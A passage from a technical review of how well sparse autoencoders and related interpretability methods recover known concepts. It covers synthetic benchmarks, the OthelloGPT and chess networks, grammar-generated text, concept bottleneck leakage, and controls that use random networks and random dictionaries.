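They also found that methods whose directions agreed more closely between random seeds tended to recover more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. This is useful because researchers can measure agreement between seeds on a real network, where they cannot measure recovery. But SAEs can also agree because they share a distortion.

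SAEs can also fail in a way that the theory of absorption does not predict. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, some of them related as parent and child. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the concepts, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merged parent and child. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the cosine similarity between a typical concept and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result, and doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

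The SAEs in the 200 runs had 10 to 28 times the true density of active latents. On an average input, roughly 75 to 120 latents were active, more than the 64 dimensions they had to reconstruct, so near-perfect reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAEs learned the true concepts. The experiment also shows that a proof about the best possible dictionary may not apply to the one that training finds.

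On real activations, explained variance can also be high when an SAE misses much of the variance outside one dominant direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a few extremely large values can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. In that case, an SAE that reconstructs this direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance loses only about 0.03 percentage points of explained variance. One dictionary in the paper explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

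### A larger benchmark with related concepts

Korznikov and colleagues' concepts occur independently, so none of them is the parent or child of another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of synthetic activations that includes such relations. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Of all the concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, and two children of the same parent never occur together. Concepts in different trees are also correlated, but more weakly, and many concepts are rare.

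The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with concepts one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities. For *L* latents and *N* concepts, with all directions scaled to length 1, it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert f_i \cdot d_j \rvert$$

The other measure ignores the latent's direction once it has been matched to a concept and asks whether it is active at the right times. If *P* is the share of its active inputs that contain the concept, and *R* is the share of inputs containing the concept on which it is active, then

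$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A latent that has no false positives but misses a third of the cases has an F1 of 0.8. A parent concept's latent might behave this way after absorption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with between 15 and 45 active latents. The Matryoshka SAE did best on both measures, with an F1 of about 0.88, although its reconstruction was poor. Supervised linear probes reached an average of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. Their score is a demanding standard for an SAE, which does not get the labelled examples that the probes had, but it shows that a linear classifier could detect the concepts from the activations.

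Some of the gap comes from the size of the SAEs rather than from bad training. They had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for real language models are also too small. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts can reduce its error by mixing concepts, so the benchmark separates the effects of size and training method less cleanly than Korznikov and colleagues' experiment does.

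Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the one that best fits the remainder. They reconstructed activations best on the benchmark but recovered the known concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, the other types of SAE explained less of the variance, while matching-pursuit SAEs explained more even though their recovery scores, MCC and F1, fell.

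Chance overlap can explain this. The best of 4,096 unrelated latents would typically remove less than 1 per cent of a random remainder's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5 per cent in 256. An extra step that picks a meaningless latent therefore removes more of the remainder when the directions are crowded into fewer dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoders can easily overfit in this way, but such overfitting is not inevitable. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, used the same benchmark to test a method that repeatedly revises all its latents together, so that evidence for one can reduce the strength of another. It recovered concepts better than ordinary SAEs did, and its advantage grew as the directions became more crowded. The objective of the extra computation seems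 to matter more than the amount.

The ranking of SAE types is not settled either. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench with a limit of 20 active latents, TopK came first, with an average best cosine of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK in their main comparison, and they trained Matryoshka with an extra loss designed to revive inactive latents. The training settings are worth checking before choosing an SAE type from synthetic results.

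### Testing the benchmarks against the truth

Researchers who work with real networks judge SAEs by indirect benchmarks, since they cannot measure recovery. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to test whether these benchmarks give better scores to better dictionaries. The audit covered the quality measures in SAEBench, a widely used suite, and three kinds could run on synthetic data:

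- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier for a concept on the few latents that best predict it, and measures its accuracy.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of several related concepts, switches off the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a probe on data where two properties always coincide, for example where every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents tied to the unwanted property and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

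Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five types at seven sparsity levels each. Three deliberately damaged SAEs served as controls. Two had random weights, one of them adjusted to the usual number of active latents, and the third had its latents' directions shuffled. Chanin also used a perfect oracle, a dictionary that contained the 4,096 most common concepts and gave their exact strengths. As a further control, some test questions were about concepts outside the oracle's list, because a good benchmark should not give an SAE a high score for concepts it does not track.

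Sparse probing scores tracked MCC reasonably well. With 16 latents, the rank correlation was 0.49 for single concepts in the list and 0.87 for logical combinations of them. But nearly every trained SAE was more than 99 per cent accurate on the single concepts, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The benchmark is therefore better at identifying poor dictionaries than at ranking good ones.

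At its standard setting of ten latents, TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC and did better on concepts outside the list than on those inside it. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at the same setting but scored the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When SCR switched off 500 latents instead of ten, its correlation fell to −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

Chanin also ran the suite on public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. These tests included two benchmarks that need real text or a real network. Automated labelling uses language models to write and score explanations of latents, and RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. The table gives the variation between five repeated runs on one SAE, as a percentage of the average score. It also shows the effect of shuffling a second SAE's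 decoder, so that every latent kept its pattern of activity but received another latent's direction.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with MCC on synthetic data | Variation between repeated runs | Score before and after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.3% | 0.858, 0.857 |
| TPP, ten latents | −0.03 | 39% | 0.046, 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.65 | 4.4% | 0.208, −0.002 |
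| Automated labelling | Cannot run | 0.5% | 0.790, 0.790 |
| RAVEL | Cannot run | 0.2% | 0.697, 0.290 |

The shuffling did not affect the results of sparse probing or automated labelling, because both use only the encoder. A label can therefore accurately describe when a latent is active but be unrelated to the latent's decoder direction. Someone who uses that direction to change the network's behaviour could get an effect that doesn't match the label and wrongly conclude that the label is inaccurate.

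TPP and SCR detected the shuffling, although they were poor at ranking SAEs in the synthetic test. Severe damage is easier to detect than a difference in quality between two plausible dictionaries. Even the SAE with random weights and a normal number of active latents scored 0.694 on automated labelling, so a score is only meaningful when compared with a random dictionary's score.

Chanin also tested the benchmarks on SAEs at successive stages of training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents switched off, the TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. In another comparison, of four similar Matryoshka SAE designs trained from three random seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. Reconstruction measures are therefore among those that best distinguish SAEs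 on a real network, although the synthetic experiments show that they are poor evidence of recovery.

### Limits of planted concepts

All these data assume that every concept is a single direction, but some concepts in real networks, such as days of the week, are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a best case, and an SAE that fails on it as having little chance of working on a real language model.

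This argument is weaker than it looks because the difficulty of recovery depends on more than the assumption about directions. The number of concepts, their frequencies and how often they occur together also matter, and nobody knows the right values of these for a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, but TopK and ordinary SAEs both recovered nearly all the directions in Choi and colleagues' easiest setting. A failure on synthetic data shows that an SAE can reconstruct well and still find the wrong concepts, but it doesn't show what share of the latents in a real dictionary are wrong. The benchmark audit has the same limit. In smaller tests on altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR and MCC among trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

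These experiments isolate dictionary faults because they use no network, but for the same reason they cannot measure how often a network lacks a concept or merges it with another. They also cannot test whether a correct latent would receive a correct label, because the planted concepts appear in no text or picture that an explainer could examine.

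## Trained networks whose concepts are known in advance

Synthetic activations have known true directions, but no network computed them. Another kind of test uses a real network trained on a task with fixed rules, such as a board game. The rules determine which concepts are present in every input. For example, a short program can work out which squares hold black discs after any sequence of Othello moves. The rules do not determine whether the network represents these concepts, or in which directions, so experimenters use probes to check. If a linear probe can read a concept from the activations but no latent matches it, the fault is in the dictionary. If the probe also fails, the fault is most likely in the network, although the network may represent the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

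### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs become theirs, so a square can change owner many times in a game. Most studies use OthelloGPT, a language model with eight layers, 512 dimensions and 25 million parameters, which learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives a list of moves such as "D3, E3" and is trained to predict a legal next move. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board.

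Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a disc of the player about to move, or holds a disc of the opponent, which makes 192 concepts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes identify a disc's owner far more accurately than its colour, and almost perfectly from the end of the fourth layer onwards. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy requires tracking flips. Classifiers that received only a record of who had placed each disc identified its current colour correctly about 80 per cent of the time. The linear probe for colour was correct only 74 per cent of the time, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For a disc's owner, the record alone gave 81 per cent accuracy and the probe 99 per cent.

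### Nine matches out of 180

In early 2024, researchers trained their own copy of this network and then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on one of its later layers. They counted a latent as a good detector of a concept if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the latent is more active on a random position with the concept than on a random position without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes scored above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 concepts. The other 12 belong to the four central squares, which are full from the start. Of the 180 concepts that the probes detected, only 9 had a latent that scored above 0.9.

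All nine detected empty squares. A square is empty if nobody has played there, so a network can identify empty squares from the list of moves without working out any flips. The best latent for a disc's owner reached 0.86 for a corner, where discs never flip. Ten SAEs with different random seeds repeatedly found the same simple concepts, mostly near the centre and in the corners.

One objection was that the network and the SAE were not good enough. The copy was trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and its error rate when predicting legal moves was about 5 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original. The SAE used the same weights for its encoder and decoder. Removing that restriction and choosing an earlier layer raised the count from 9 to 33, so some of the failure came from avoidable choices. The copy's weakness probably explains less of it, because another group reported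 very similar results on the original network.

Other researchers objected to the list of concepts because the network is trained to predict legal moves, so its later layers may depend more on patterns across several squares than on the state of each square. One of the SAE's latents was most active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. This pattern is easy to describe, but it is not among the 180 concepts, so the latent did not count in the evaluation.

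The SAE could also have produced such a latent from a network that represents every square separately. Exactly 64 of the 192 concepts are true at any moment, one for each square, whereas an SAE is designed for data in which few concepts are present at once. An L1 penalty can also favour merging here, as it does with Tax Court citations. If runs of five discs are common, one latent for the run incurs a smaller penalty than five latents for the separate squares. The latent for F2 to F6 therefore cannot show whether the network or the SAE combined the squares.

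The known facts about the board can be divided into units in more than one way. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts that the network combines. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a probe of this kind, with one vector for each square and one for each state. It was 99.2 per cent accurate, compared with 99.4 per cent for separate probes for every square, and used 58 per cent as many parameters. Both descriptions fit the activations almost equally well, so a dictionary's units could be sensible without matching the 192 concepts.

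### How far coverage has improved

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT. They trained as many again on a chess network of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games. Their dictionaries had up to 8,192 latents. For each concept *g* in a set *G*, they found the latent *i* that predicted it best, and averaged the results:

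$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(i, g)$$

The second score, board reconstruction, uses all the latents together. A latent counts as evidence for a concept if the concept is present in at least 95 per cent of the positions where the latent is active. The score is the F1 of the board rebuilt from this evidence.

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
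|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAE | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Best SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Together the latents encode most of the board, but a typical concept has no latent of its own. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents detect a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a latent reliably indicates the knight, but it misses every position where the knight is there without the pawn. A search for a "knight on f3" latent could therefore fail even though the network represents that concept.

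The coverage of 0.52 is hard to compare with the earlier 9 out of 180, because coverage is an average and the earlier figure counts latents above a threshold. The 0.52 may also be too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation code divides by 192 Othello concepts but scores only 128 of them, so the highest possible coverage is 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, the corrected value is 0.78. But not every number in the table can have been calculated this way, since the probes scored 0.99, which is above that maximum.

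Newer types of SAE have barely changed the result. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant difference between Matryoshka and older types on either score. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared eight types on OthelloGPT, and coverage still peaked at about 0.5 before any correction. With the best-scoring settings for each type, an average of 219 latents were active, in a network with only 512 dimensions. The board seems to need a dense description, so Othello may be an unusually hard case for a method that depends on sparsity.

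### Concepts that the network may lack

Karvonen and colleagues also tested some properties of board positions that depend on several pieces at once, both on the chess network and on an untrained network of the same design. The results are all F1 scores.

| Chess concept | Probe | Best latent | Best latent, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
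| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Both the network and the dictionary did well on "in check". For "can give check", the best SAE latent on the trained network did only slightly better than the best one on the untrained network, so its score is weak evidence that the SAE partly captured the concept. A latent that was active on every position would also score 0.52 if 35 per cent of positions had the concept, since its precision would be 0.35 and its recall 1. The probe's score of 0.93 shows that the trained network represents the concept, so the fault is clearly in the dictionary.

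Forks and pins are different because the probes also did poorly on them. A better SAE might still improve on 0.38, but it would be unlikely to find a clean direction that a probe trained on labelled examples had not found. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the network does not represent these concepts linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to establish whether it represents them at all.

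A label can fail even when the board is known. One chess latent was active when there was a knight on e2 or e7. These squares are mirror images, and the network represents the board from the point of view of the player to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the latent detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. An explainer who described positions only from White's side would have reported an arbitrary pair of squares, making a coherent latent look like a mixture.

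Probes can read the board accurately from a network even if the network does not use the board as the rules require. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. It could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another that led to the same board. When experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. It may have memorised common sequences, even though its predictions and the board probes looked nearly perfect on ordinary games.

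Changing the network can also make its concepts easier to find. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess networks and measured the coverage of their neurons directly. A network with wide hidden layers reached 0.53, while an SAE on a narrower network, with about the same total number of parameters, reached 0.45. They then built a network that sends each token through two of eight subnetworks and keeps most neurons inactive. It scored 0.84 on board reconstruction, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters in use and about the same prediction loss. Networks that do a task equally well can therefore differ in how many readable units they have. Designing for readability does not always work, however, since an earlier type of neuron intended to be easier to interpret scored only 0.34.

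### Text from a known grammar

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, brought this kind of test closer to ordinary language by using a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used two existing language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and kept their weights fixed, so the grammar supplied correct labels but did not determine what the models had learned. Linear probes confirmed that the models represented the concepts. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others.

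The experimenters could also make two concepts occur together more often, such as positive sentiment and science. Until the correlation reached about 0.9, probes identified the concepts best, usually by a wide margin. Among the SAEs, TopK and a type that learns from the difference between the activations of paired sentences did well. SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the grammar's sentences, so the narrow training text probably did not cause the gap between SAEs and probes.

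To see what was going wrong, Mueller and colleagues calculated how much each latent *i* contributed to predicting each concept *j*. These contributions, $R_{ij}$, add up to 1 for each concept. Completeness measures how far a single latent carries the concept:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}$$

With the logarithm scaled suitably, this is 1 if only one latent contributes to the prediction and 0 if all latents contribute equally. A similar measure shows whether each latent helps to predict only one concept. The latents scored well on the second measure but had low completeness. It generally took about ten latents to predict a concept as well as the whole dictionary could. Someone who read the label of just one of those latents might think the label too narrow, even if it were accurate.

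Mueller and colleagues found that using latents that had looked well separated to change the models' activations also changed other concepts. They set the latent most correlated with a concept to five times its highest normal strength, then used probes on the last layer to see which concepts had changed. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. In Gemma-2-2B, with little correlation between concepts in the training sentences, this ratio averaged 0.45 for TopK SAEs and 0.25 for ordinary ones. For sentiment, the total covers eight values of other concepts, so a ratio of 0.45 means that each changed, on average, by a little over a quarter as much as the intended value.

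The effect of changing two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the latents did not interfere with one another. Each latent's direction therefore affected several concepts by itself, even though the latent was active on only one. The experiment does not show why. The dictionary may have given the latent an imprecise direction, or the later layers of the model may link the concepts. Some of the side effects could also come from using five times the normal strength.

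### The right concept from the wrong part of the image

A concept bottleneck network can predict a named concept correctly for the wrong reason. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), using simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several fixed positions. The shapes were independent, so knowing the shape on the left did not help predict the one on the right.

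For each concept, they kept the pixels that showed the relevant shape fixed and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would alter the prediction as much as possible. If $g(x)_j$ is the predicted probability of concept *j* on image *x*, and *x′* is a changed image, their measure for *k* concepts is

$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{x'} \lvert g(x')_j - g(x)_j \rvert$$

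A seven-layer network predicted every concept correctly on ordinary images but had a leakage of 1.0. Changes elsewhere in the image could completely reverse its predictions. Shallower networks had less leakage, though never below 0.4. The number of layers affected leakage more than the number of parameters did.

This test shows that irrelevant pixels can change a prediction, but the search may produce images unlike any that the network would normally receive. When Raman and colleagues covered a shape instead, the same network's prediction for that shape changed by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.05 when they covered a different shape. A network that used only the correct shape might well show the 0.50 change, because with that shape covered, always predicting a triangle or always predicting a square would be wrong half the time. This network therefore seems to use mostly the right part of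 ordinary images.

Photographs of birds gave stronger evidence of a fault. Covering the body part that a concept described changed the prediction by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the network still predicted the colour of a bird's tail with the tail covered. Raman and colleagues think it inferred the colour from the head or body. Checking the label "tail colour" against ordinary photographs would not expose this model fault, because the label matches the correct answers, but testing the network on a bird with an unusual tail would.

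Correlations between concepts make such shortcuts accurate. Suppose that *s* clues elsewhere in the image each occur with probability at least β, and each makes the tail colour at least 1 − α certain. Raman and colleagues derive an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

for a predictor that never uses the tail. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this is about 0.08. (The second term treats the clues as independent, which parts of a real bird are not.) Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the networks' predictions less dependent on other concepts.

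Newer bottleneck designs have not clearly solved the problem. Two of them reduced leakage on the simple shapes from 1.0 to 0.72 and 0.64, but covering an irrelevant shape now changed their predictions by 0.36 and 0.33, almost as much as covering the relevant one. On the bird photographs, covering any part had less effect than before, and covering the relevant part still had hardly more effect than covering an irrelevant one.

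Planted associations can also distort the results of methods that look for concepts after training. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elements, a set of artificial images in which the researchers could control how often colours, shapes and textures occurred together. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. The concept activation vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test images, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use colour. That is plausible but not certain, because a network could use red, when present, as a clue to a triangle and still recognise triangles of other colours.

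### Do the results carry over to large models?

Concepts could be easier or harder for an SAE to recover from ordinary text than from a board game. Any one sentence contains few concepts, which suits a sparse dictionary better than a board where every square always has a state. But text has far more concepts overall, many of them rare, and they can't be listed from a set of rules. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply only to chess and Othello and that their choice of concepts may have left out important ones. A coverage of 0.5 on a board is therefore a poor estimate of coverage in a commercial language model.

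The ranking of SAE types may not carry over either, since it changed even between comparisons on the same synthetic data. Probes have been more consistent, identifying known concepts better than SAEs in Othello, chess and the grammar experiment, which included a model with two billion parameters. That experiment covered only four broad concepts, however, and Mueller and colleagues say their sentences cover a far narrower range than the text researchers usually train SAEs on.

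The comparison between a probe and the best latent should transfer to large models more easily than the scores, because it needs only labelled examples of one concept. For example, someone could run it on passages with and without legal citations. But without a game or grammar to generate the labels, the passages with citations might also contain the word "court" more often, and the probe could learn to detect that word instead.

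## Controls that randomise one part of the chain

Few researchers have a grammar or a game that supplies the right concepts for their network, but anyone who can train an SAE can replace one stage of the explanation with a random version and repeat the scoring. If the score barely changes, the original score carried little information about that stage.

One way to express the result is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

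$$R = \frac{S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose the labels of an SAE's latents score 0.90 on average, where guessing gives 0.5. If they still score 0.88 after the replacement, *R* is 0.95, and a high score is little evidence that the original stage was working. If they score 0.52, *R* is 0.05, and the score depends almost entirely on that stage. But a high *R* does not show that the original stage was faulty, because the score could be about the same whether that stage worked or not.

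When one stage is randomised, the later stages can partly compensate for it. A random network needs a new SAE and new labels, and both will fit whatever structure the random activations have. Randomising the labels is the only control that leaves the rest of the chain unchanged.

### A random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the network itself in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compared trained networks from Pythia, a family of open language models, with three random versions of each, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the network before training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings,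 the vectors that stand for each token at the network's input and output.

They also needed a case in which labelling should fail, so they gave the trained network a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. Even a word like "court" then had no consistent representation.

Llama-3.1-70B then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and used them in the fuzzing test. Scores for trained and random networks were nearly the same, while scores for the case with inconsistent token vectors stayed close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. More training data and other dictionary sizes did not change this pattern. The label score therefore depended on each token having a consistent vector, but hardly at all on whether the network had been trained.

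Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The text itself may already consist of sparse concepts, which a random network passes on. If an input is a sparse sum *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions and *z* holds their strengths, then multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The multiplication changes the concepts' directions but not their strengths, so an SAE can still find the same concepts afterwards. Alternatively, a random network may add sparse structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs were about as easy to describe sparsely whether the inputs were sparse sums or Gaussian noise. They do not determine which explanation matters more in Pythia.

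Many of the latents from random networks, which have learned nothing, are very simple. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company name and in "Tony Stark". This latent should be easy to describe, but the explainer wrote that it responds to nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which is a labelling fault.

Two latents from the trained Pythia-6.9B show that a label's score can be a poor guide to its quality. One latent was active on part of the names Kreep, Kreikas and Kregen. Its label, which described words starting with "Re" that suggest repetition or renewal, scored 0.961. The other was active on mentions of Procter & Gamble in all five printed examples. Its label, "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", could apply to almost any text but scored 0.713. Someone relying on the scores would keep the first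 label, which is wrong, and might discard the second latent as incoherent.

To measure what the label score misses, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token *v*, in the examples used to write its label, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is zero for a latent that is active on only one token, and it rises as the activity spreads to more tokens. It increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, so the random networks' latents mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens.

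Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, since the latents with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy but no meaning. It is more useful when read together with the label score. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. The trained network also had latents with both high entropy and good scores, such as one for parts of actors' and directors' names, which scored 0.900. A latent for legal citations would belong in this group, because it has to be active on names, numbers and abbreviations that also occur elsewhere.

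An early version of the paper concluded that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. The published version makes the narrower claim that a high average label score is not enough to show that SAEs on real networks learn meaningful latents. It adds that the result does not imply that they fail to do so. This fits the replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse. Another noted that single-token latents are the easiest to label, and that an SAE on a trained network can find latents for a token's position, which one would not expect from a random network.

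According to the thread, Bricken and colleagues had tried the control in 2023 on a one-layer language model. With random weights, they found many single-token latents, and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code. They could not find sensible labels for the second kind. People who looked at the latents could therefore see a difference that did not show up in the later study's average score.

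Random networks also do badly when the concept cannot be read from a single token. In the board-game experiments, the best SAE on an untrained network scored 0.08 for rebuilding the Othello board, compared with 0.95 on the trained one. So the choice of concepts in a test partly determines whether a score depends on the network. If the citation latent scores 0.95, it is better to search the random network's dictionary for a latent that is active on the same passages than to compare the score with that network's average. If such a latent exists, the trained latent's score is no evidence that training taught the network about citations.

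A *low* score is just as hard to trace to the network. Label scores in the trained Pythia-6.9B fell in the later layers, where entropy was higher. The two first-layer latents that Heap and colleagues printed scored 0.961 and 0.970, and the two from the last layer they examined scored 0.713 and 0.625. The later latents may be incoherent, or they may be more abstract and the explainer could not describe them.

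### A random dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment showed that good reconstruction can go with poor recovery, also tested random dictionaries on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained three handicapped kinds of SAE next to ordinary ones:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent has a random direction that never changes. Training can only adjust the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
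- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate a latent. Training sets only the threshold for activity and the decoder.

The table gives results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing used the best latent or the best five latents for each concept, and the causal editing results come from the RAVEL test.

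| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the labelling test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and then judged whether new passages would activate them. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on all four measures, so good scores on these measures do not establish that an SAE has found meaningful latents.

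That summary uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE does well on reconstruction, labels and editing, but it is worse than the frozen decoder at probing. The frozen decoder does badly at editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value $d_0$ has the form

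$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where *u* can be any direction perpendicular to $d_0$. Training can therefore give each latent a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given concept. That is correct, but a latent can be useful without coming so close.

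They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent's cosine with a perpendicular concept can reach only about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681. This is better evidence for their argument than the main result, although 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical overlap between random directions.

Controls that freeze a part completely are easier to interpret, as long as the measure uses that part. Probing and labelling use only the encoder, so freezing the decoder should not hurt them much, but freezing the encoder does. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of the SAE's latents had a label score above 0.7, whereas the average score for the trained SAE was 0.90. Probing with one latent kept 62 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Label scores therefore carry information about the encoder. A good probing score gives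 less information, because a dictionary with 73,728 latents will contain some that line up with a concept by chance.

Editing does use the decoder's directions. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One SAE on Llama-3-8B failed to train, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, so its gain over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

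This floor also matters for the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.512 for editing and the soft-frozen one 0.509. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.533 and 0.519. The random baselines score close to the trained SAEs here mainly because the trained SAEs barely edit anything either.

Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases do not show that the dictionaries are equal. The trained SAE in the table had a standard deviation of 0.026 between seeds when probing with one latent, almost as large as its lead of 0.029 over the frozen decoder.

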